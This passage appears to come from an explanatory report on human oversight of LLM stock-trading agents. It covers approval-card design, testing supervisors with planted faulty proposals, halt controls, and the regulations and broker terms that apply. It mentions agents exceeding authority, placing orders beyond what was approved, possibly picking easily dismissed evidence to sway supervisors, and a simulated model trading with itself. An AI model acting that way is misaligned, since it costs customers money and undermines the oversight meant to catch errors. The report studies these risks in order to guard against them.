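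A better layout might help people find errors. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) divided mathematical reasoning into steps that a reader could check one at a time, with links to the facts each step used. Users rated this format as more useful and easier to use than ordinary reasoning. Those ratings are weak evidence that the layout improves error detection, because people in the previous experiment preferred the formats in which they found fewer errors.

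#### When explanations helped

Bansal and colleagues list earlier experiments in which people became more accurate with AI explanations. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and about 75% of the time with the AI's help. The AI alone spotted them 87% of the time. It was so much better than its users that any feature that made them agree with it would have raised their score, and they would have done better still by accepting every answer. We shouldn't assume that a trading agent has such an advantage over the market.

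When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to be wary because most of these errors were obvious to a human reader. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people worse at handling wrong advice.

The effort of checking may explain much of this pattern. Lim and colleagues cite Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that people check only when the effort is low enough. A supervisor can confirm "The headline came out at 9:57" in five seconds if the card links to the article, but has no way to confirm "The market has not yet priced in the news" before the order expires. An approval card should favour the first kind of statement and label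 the second as opinion.

### Approving, stopping and reviewing

None of these participants supervised a trading agent, so the next table is inferred from their behaviour. It covers the three moments when a supervisor is most likely to read an explanation.

| | Approving an entry | Deciding whether to stop | Reviewing a closed trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Minutes | Seconds | As long as necessary |
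| Is the result known? | No | Only the loss so far | Yes |
| Most useful knowledge | The company and the market | What the agent should be doing | How the agent's rules and software work |
| What to show first | Evidence | Orders and positions from the broker | The record as it was before the order |

Approval most resembles the experiments, and its main danger is over-reliance. Expertise matters because beginners can't see some faults. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, asked four AI services to score the 35 shares in Spain's main index every month for ten months. The answers contained misunderstood financial concepts, outdated or invented information, and errors carried from one step to the next. In the most closely supervised version, a person reviewed and corrected each answer. A professional analyst could do that for a trading agent, but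 many retail customers couldn't, and a longer explanation wouldn't give them the missing knowledge.

Deciding whether to halt the agent takes less expertise. A customer who approved one order and sees 12 knows that something is wrong. The agent might explain that it is splitting the purchase to get a better price, which sounds reasonable and could be true. But halting a working agent for ten minutes usually means only a missed trade, while a faulty one can keep buying as the supervisor reads its explanation. The stop screen should therefore show the agent's explanation only after the halt, and the halt button should have no forced delay.

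Knowing how a trade turned out can bias a supervisor's review of it. A supervisor who knows that record 412 led to a loss of $932 will probably find its rationale unconvincing, but would have judged the same rationale less harshly after a gain of $900. The software can hide the outcome at first and show the question "Would you approve this purchase again?" It should do this for winning trades too, since the agent may have followed a bad rule and been lucky. This precaution is based on common sense rather than on the experiments above, but it adds only a few seconds to each review.

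### Changes to the approval card

The times in this table are rough estimates for one card.

| Change | Support | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Show the evidence before the recommendation | Moderate: Buçinca and colleagues' delays reduced over-reliance but did not raise overall accuracy | 1 minute |
| Show the strongest contrary fact | Weak: in Bansal and colleagues' tests, people agreed less with doubtful advice but were no more accurate | 20 seconds |
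| Ask for a reason on approval | Indirect: it requires some thought, as the delays did | 30 seconds |

With three cards a day, these changes would increase the supervisor's daily reading time from nine minutes to about 15. That is about five minutes per card, so a card that expires after ten minutes leaves enough time to read it.

Hiding the recommendation is harder in trading than with pictures of food, because a supervisor who receives a card already knows that the agent wants to trade. The card can still show the evidence first, such as the headline, prices and current position, and have the supervisor enter the most they would put into this share today before they see the size of the agent's order. If they enter $10,000 and the order is for $30,000, they have a reason to look again. However, people hold on to their first answers. In the pension experiment, where everyone chose before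 seeing the advice, those who revised their portfolios moved only about halfway to the recommendation, and a beginner's first guess may not deserve that much weight.

Bansal and colleagues tested a display that highlighted evidence for the AI's answer and, when the AI was unsure, evidence for the opposite answer too. The supervisor's card could similarly include a fact that counts against the AI's decision. For record 412, this might be "The company published these earnings six hours before the headline". Code or a separate model should select the fact from the record, since the trading model could choose one that is easy to dismiss. If the search finds nothing, the card should show "none found in the stored data" so that the supervisor doesn't read a blank space as approval.

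Supervisors who are asked to explain each approval in an empty text box soon write only "OK" or "looks good". It would be better to ask them which item of evidence mattered most and what would have led them to reject. Even if the answers don't improve the decision, they record the supervisor's thinking before the result is known, which is useful in a later review.

Firms can also change what they reward. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment with 180 people, a different incentive scheme significantly reduced over-reliance. A firm might start by not linking an approver's bonus to the number of trades the agent makes.

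### Planting bad proposals

A supervisor who has approved 200 proposals in a row may be overseeing a good agent or may have stopped reading them. To tell the difference, the software can occasionally send a proposal with a known fault and record whether the supervisor rejects it.

The planted fault should be one that code would miss, because the pre-trade limits already block oversized orders. The mistakes that Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk found are a good source of such faults. A planted card might present last quarter's earnings as new, describe a falling profit margin as growth, or use a headline about a company with a similar name. Lim and colleagues asked people to locate each error as well as detect it. Supervisors should have to do the same with the card, so that a lucky rejection doesn't count as finding the error.

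Some precautions are necessary with a live account:

- A program outside the agent creates the card and discards the order if the supervisor approves it. The supervisor should test this with a simulated broker first.
- The agent never receives the planted proposal, or it might treat it as one of its own past decisions.
- The supervisor knows that planted cards exist and learns the answer immediately after each one.
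- The program sends none while a real card is waiting or an alert is active.

With three real cards a day and one planted card for every ten real ones, the supervisor sees about six planted cards a month, which take around half an hour to review. A supervisor who catches 14 of 20 planted cards has a detection rate of 70%, with a 95% interval from about 48% to 85%. That is precise enough to identify someone who approves everything, but not to compare two good supervisors. The rate may also overstate how well the supervisor catches real faults, because people miss more faults when faults are rare, and real ones should be rarer than one card in 11.

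Scoring supervisors only on the bad proposals they catch would reward those who reject nearly everything. The program should therefore also send them past proposals that someone has checked and found sound. Rejecting 14 of 20 bad proposals shows that a supervisor can tell the two kinds apart if they reject only two of 20 sound ones, but not if they reject 14 of those as well.

A firm can use the same cards to test the explanations. The program shows the agent's rationale on a random half of the planted and sound cards. If the rationale raised detection from 50% to 70%, the firm would need about 93 planted cards in each half to have an 80% chance of confirming the improvement. Ten supervisors would review that many in roughly three months. If detection is lower with the rationale, the firm can move the rationale to a second screen that opens only after the supervisor has decided.

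## Checking the design against the law and the broker's terms

A firm and a retail customer running identical trading agents can have different legal duties. Most rules on automated trading bind investment firms, brokers and trading venues. Customers who trade only their own money have few legal duties when supervising an agent, but the broker's terms usually make them responsible for whatever it does.

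In Europe, the main rules are in RTS 6, an EU regulation that has applied since January 2018 to investment firms that trade by algorithm. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer determines details such as an order's timing, price or quantity with limited or no human intervention. This definition predates LLM trading agents but covers them. A firm whose staff approve every order might argue that the definition doesn't cover it, but it should get legal advice before relying on that argument.

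### Cancelling orders and closing positions

Article 12 of RTS 6 requires an investment firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue it uses. This ability, which the regulation calls "kill functionality", must cover clients' orders as well as those of the firm's own traders. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. Its compliance staff must either have access to the control or be able at all times to reach someone who does.

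ESMA accepts a mixture of procedures and switches for the control, not just a single button, provided that one decision can withdraw all orders or any subset of them. A firm could therefore leave a protective stop order in place while withdrawing the others.

Article 14, not Article 12, covers positions such as the 300 shares in the running example. It requires a written continuity plan with arrangements for shutting down an algorithm and managing outstanding orders and positions. The firm can plan to sell the shares, keep them or offset the risk with another trade. It must also be able to shut down without creating disorderly trading conditions, so an emergency close that sold a $10 million position in one market order could itself cause a legal problem.

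A companion regulation, RTS 7, separately requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's orders in certain cases, such as when the member's own systems can't cancel them and the member asks the venue to.

In the United States, the SEC's market access rule, 15c3-5, applies to brokers that have direct access to an exchange or give customers such access. Before orders reach the market, these brokers must block any that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like errors because of their price, size or duplication. The broker must control these checks itself. If a retail broker passes its orders to another firm, the rule applies to whichever firm has the connection to the exchange.

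The American rule doesn't mention cancelling open orders or closing positions. A broker still needs a plan for both, because the SEC faulted Knight Capital under this rule for having no procedures to guide its staff when its systems failed.

### Limits, alerts and annual reviews

RTS 6 requires firms to use several of the limits found in a well-designed agent. Article 15 requires limits on each order's price, value and volume, on the number of messages sent to a venue, and on how many times a strategy can repeat. Once a strategy reaches the repeat limit, the system must disable itself until a designated employee switches it back on. A halt after five orders in a minute, with a lock that only a person can clear, is one way to meet that requirement.

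A firm may let a blocked order through only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it. The agent therefore can't be allowed to override a limit.

Article 16 requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk function to monitor the firm's algorithms in real time whenever they are sending orders. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. The firm must also have a process for acting on each alert, because fast alerts don't help if nobody escalates them, as happened at Citigroup.

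Comparing the agent's record with the broker's report every minute is adequate for a retail customer, but Article 17 requires a firm to compare its records in real time if its brokers and venues supply their data in real time. The firm's software would have to process each fill as it arrives instead of asking the broker for an update every minute.

RTS 6 also requires an annual self-assessment. The risk function writes a validation report, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. The assessment includes a stress test at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months. The American market access rule also requires an annual review, and the broker's chief executive must certify that the controls comply.

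#### Changes to a model or prompt

Language models make the rules on software changes harder to apply. Under Article 11 of RTS 6, a person designated by senior management must review every material change before it goes live. The firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. RTS 6 doesn't mention prompts, but rewriting one can change an agent's trades as much as new code can, so a firm should treat a substantial rewrite as a material change.

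RTS 6 doesn't apply to a private paper account like AllPath's, where nightly changes to the trading rules began taking effect automatically. At a firm subject to RTS 6, a person would have to review any material change before it took effect.

A firm remains fully responsible when it buys its software, and Article 4 requires it to have enough knowledge and documentation to comply. A provider might update its model without the firm's involvement, so the firm should use a fixed, dated version where the provider offers one. It can then test the next version before switching.

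### Does the law require an explanation?

None of these rules requires a firm to explain a model's reasoning for a particular trade, such as the 300-share purchase in record 412. The closest provision in RTS 6 is Article 2, which requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms operate. That could cover what data the agent receives, what limits apply and who can stop it.

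The rules on records also cover orders rather than the reasons behind them. EU and UK firms must keep data on their orders and transactions for five years. RTS 6 adds a detailed record format for high-frequency trading, which relies on very fast connections and large numbers of messages. An LLM trading agent that takes minutes to decide will not normally qualify as high-frequency.

SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 require American brokers to record the terms of each order, any change or cancellation, and the times they received and executed it. Brokers must keep these records for three years, even for orders that were never executed. The broker won't have a record of a decision to hold, because it produces no order, or of an order blocked by the customer's own software, because the broker never receives it.

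Electronic records must be kept either in a form that nobody can alter or in a system that logs every change and can recreate the original. A hash chain alone can't meet the second option, because it can't restore a deleted record.

If a regulator asks why the agent bought, a firm that stores the agent's rationales can supply the one for that trade, along with the inputs and any replay results. Presenting the rationale as the established cause of the purchase could mislead the regulator.

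### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act has rules on logs and human oversight, mainly for systems it classifies as high-risk. The financial uses on its high-risk list are assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance. Trading isn't on the list, so an agent that only buys and sells shares will not normally count as high-risk. If a broker used the same model to decide which individuals could borrow money to trade, that use might fall under the entry on creditworthiness.

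Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically over their lifetime. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to disregard the system's output and halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 14 also covers automation bias, or over-reliance on the system's output.

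Article 86 comes closer to a right to an explanation. People significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask for the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it. This still wouldn't require a faithful account of the model's computation.

A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the systems on the list and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act's duties for professional users don't apply to retail customers who run an agent for personal use.

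Article 14 doesn't bind most trading agents, but whether the agent halts in a "safe state" is a useful test for any emergency stop. A halt that leaves the 300 shares without an exit order may fail that test.

### What regulators have told firms about agents

FINRA added a section on generative AI to its annual oversight report, published on December 9, 2025, according to Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025). The section, *GenAI*, lists risks such as agents that act without human approval or exceed their authority. It suggests storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version was used.

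Law firms differ on how much AI agents change a broker's duties. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* argues that these duties "shift materially" once an AI system can act rather than only generate text. Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026) emphasises that firms remain responsible, with no new requirements specific to the technology. Sheppard Mullin's reading is closer to FINRA's text, which describes its suggestions as things that firms "may wish to consider". Firms are still bound by FINRA's existing rules, including Rule 3110, which requires a reasonably designed system of supervision.

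The suggestions are also mainly for firms that develop or use agents themselves. They don't settle how far a broker must supervise an agent that a customer has connected from outside.

On June 23, 2026, seven Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked the SEC whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes a broker's duties on supervision, records and acting in the customer's best interest (Foster and Sherman et al., 2026). They also asked when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether the SEC had required or recommended funding limits, approval procedures or transaction logs. Their letter contained 13 questions, which they asked the SEC to answer by July 31.

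A letter from members of Congress doesn't create a duty for brokers, and by late August Finder knew of no public reply to it. The SEC's chairman had already argued for a light touch towards new technology that May, in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (Atkins, 2026). He praised the SEC's decision in the late 1990s to give electronic trading systems room to innovate. His position makes strict new rules less likely in the near future, but the existing rules still apply.

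The UK's FCA reminded firms using agentic AI that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). ESMA took the same position in a 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services, which held a firm's management responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them.

India's regulator, SEBI, has gone further on retail trading. Its February 2025 circular requires every algorithmic order to carry an identifier from the exchange, and exchanges must be able to stop all orders with a given identifier. The circular also separates algorithms whose logic users can see and reproduce from "black box" ones. Anyone who provides a black-box algorithm must register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on it. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm again.

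An LLM trading agent would probably count as a black box. The report on it would explain the strategy as its provider understands it, which is more than RTS 6 requires. But it wouldn't explain individual trades or show that the model follows the strategy.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Suppose the agent misreads an instruction and buys 600 shares instead of 300, and the price then falls from $100 to $92. The extra 300 shares lose $2,400. Under the terms of the five firms in Finder's comparison, the customer should expect to bear that loss.

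| Product | Terms on the agent's decisions |
|---|---|
| Robinhood Agentic Trading | Customer assumes all risk for the agent's trades |
| Public Agents | Customer alone judges whether a strategy is suitable and must verify the instructions before activation |
| SoFi Composer | Customer makes the final decision on every trade; departing from the strategy's logic is at the customer's own risk |
| Coinbase for Agents | Output may be inaccurate or incomplete; customer takes full responsibility for trading |
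| Coinbase Advisor | Coinbase is registered as a fiduciary, which must act in the client's interest, but the customer still takes full responsibility for trading |
| Webull MCP Server | Customer must verify orders and monitor positions; Webull accepts no liability for losses from AI-directed decisions |

In the United States, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) doesn't cover losses from a fall in a share's value or from a trade that the customer didn't intend. It replaces up to $500,000 of missing assets when a brokerage fails, including up to $250,000 in cash.

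The broker's terms may not settle every legal question. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) argues that Robinhood's disclosures don't eliminate the harder regulatory questions. US securities law also voids any contract term that waives compliance with the SEC's rules, so a broker with market access must still block duplicate orders even if its customers have accepted all the risk of their agents. It's less clear what happens when every order is within the limits but the agent has made a bad decision.

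Customers also have legal duties, because the rules against market manipulation apply to anyone who trades. If an agent buys from itself, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in some simulated sessions, the trades could look like manipulation in a real market. According to LexBlog, Robinhood's terms suggest that the customer is responsible even if the agent breaks the law.

#### Which records the customer gets

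Robinhood's Activity section lists each order but may not include the agent's reasons. No entry in Finder's comparison mentions a downloadable log of the model's inputs and rationales, so customers should keep their own.

In a dispute, the customer needs evidence of where the fault began. If the agent's log contains one request for 300 shares and the broker filled it twice, the customer has a reasonable claim against the broker. If the log contains two requests with different identifiers, the fault was in the agent's software. The customer should also save the original instruction, the approval setting at the time and a dated copy of the terms.

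Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains that an outside agent can trade only in its dedicated account but can read the account numbers, positions, balances and transactions for all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Once an AI provider has this data, the provider's own terms govern it, according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*. Disconnecting the agent prevents further access but may not delete the data the provider already holds.

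#### What disconnecting leaves behind

Disconnecting an agent at Robinhood may leave its orders in the market. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, the terms for employees who tested an early version of the in-app agent, disabling the agent doesn't cancel orders Robinhood has already received. Neither does pausing an automation, a task that can run as often as once a minute. These aren't the customers' terms, but they are a good reason to check the order list after disconnecting and cancel any unwanted orders by hand.

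The testing agreement also warns employees not to make formal complaints through the agent's chat, because the agent doesn't record or forward them. Customers should likewise report a disputed trade through the broker's official complaints channel.

### Firms that block outside agents

In October 2026, several large American financial firms restricted agents that log in with a customer's password. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced on October 13 that the bank would not let outside agents act in customer accounts. Charles Schwab, one of the largest American retail brokers, followed on October 16. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, told Bloomberg that Schwab blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move clients' money, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026).

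Both firms still allow agents to read some data. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) reports that JPMorgan lets agents see balances through approved data-sharing services but not make payments, and has set no date for direct access. Schwab is using MCP, the standard that Robinhood uses for trading, to build its own connections for outside agents. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* reports that Schwab's approach doesn't let agents move money or execute trades. A broker may therefore support MCP without allowing agents to trade.

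One concern is control, because a bank can't easily distinguish an agent from the customer when both use the same password, and the agent then has all the customer's permissions. Another is liability. Wurster asked, "something could go wrong and who's liable?", as quoted in Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*. Banks also have a commercial motive, because agents could automatically move customers' cash to accounts that pay more interest. This could cost banks $47 billion a year, according to one estimate in the National Law Review article.

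The restrictions aren't evidence that agents have caused widespread harm. International Business Times UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that news reports about the restrictions don't establish that unauthorised transfers or customer losses have been widespread.

Under JPMorgan's new digital terms, which take effect on January 1, 2027, customers who give an agent access authorise everything it does. Wells Fargo hasn't blocked agents, but it can end an agent's access at any time. Since November 24, its online terms have treated every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer.

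Like an unplanned halt, losing access this way would leave the 300 shares in the running example without their $97 exit. Customers should therefore use a connection the broker officially supports for trading, place a stop order with the broker, and know how to sell the shares themselves.

### Duties and the evidence to keep

The table lists the main duties for an agent that trades shares. The last column suggests evidence that would help show compliance, including some that the rules don't require.

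| Duty | Source | Who must comply | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel any or all open orders at once | RTS 6, Article 12 | EU and UK investment firms | Timed results of each drill; names of those who can use the control |
| Plan for positions after a shutdown | RTS 6, Article 14 | EU and UK investment firms | The written plan; results of its annual test |
| Cancel a member's orders in certain emergencies | RTS 7 | Trading venues | For the firm using the venue, the emergency contact and procedure |
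| Block oversized, mispriced or repeated orders | RTS 6, Article 15; SEC Rule 15c3-5 | EU and UK investment firms; US brokers with market access | Limit settings; test orders that the system rejected; any exceptions and who authorised them |
| Alert staff within five seconds and reconcile records | RTS 6, Articles 16 and 17 | EU and UK investment firms | Times of alerts and responses; differences found and their causes |
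| Review the controls every year | RTS 6, Article 9; SEC Rule 15c3-5 | EU and UK investment firms; US brokers with market access | Validation report; chief executive's certificate in the US |
| Review material changes before they go live | RTS 6, Articles 5 and 11 | EU and UK investment firms | Old and new versions of code, prompts and models; who approved each change and when |
| Keep order records | EU and UK rules, five years; SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4, three years | Investment firms; US brokers | Orders, changes, cancellations, fills and their times |
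| Supervise the firm's own AI tools | FINRA Rule 3110 | US brokers that are FINRA members | Written procedures; prompts, outputs and model versions |
| Provide logs and human oversight | EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 14 | Providers and professional users of high-risk systems | For most trading agents, a short note on why the system isn't high-risk |
| Tag orders and register algorithms | SEBI's 2025 circular | Indian exchanges, brokers and algorithm providers | Exchange identifier; research report for a black-box algorithm |
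| Avoid manipulative trading | Market abuse laws | Everyone who trades, including retail customers | Results of checks for self-trading; the agent's instructions |
| Monitor the agent and bear its losses | The broker's terms | Retail customers | Dated terms and settings; instructions; decision records; the broker's order history |
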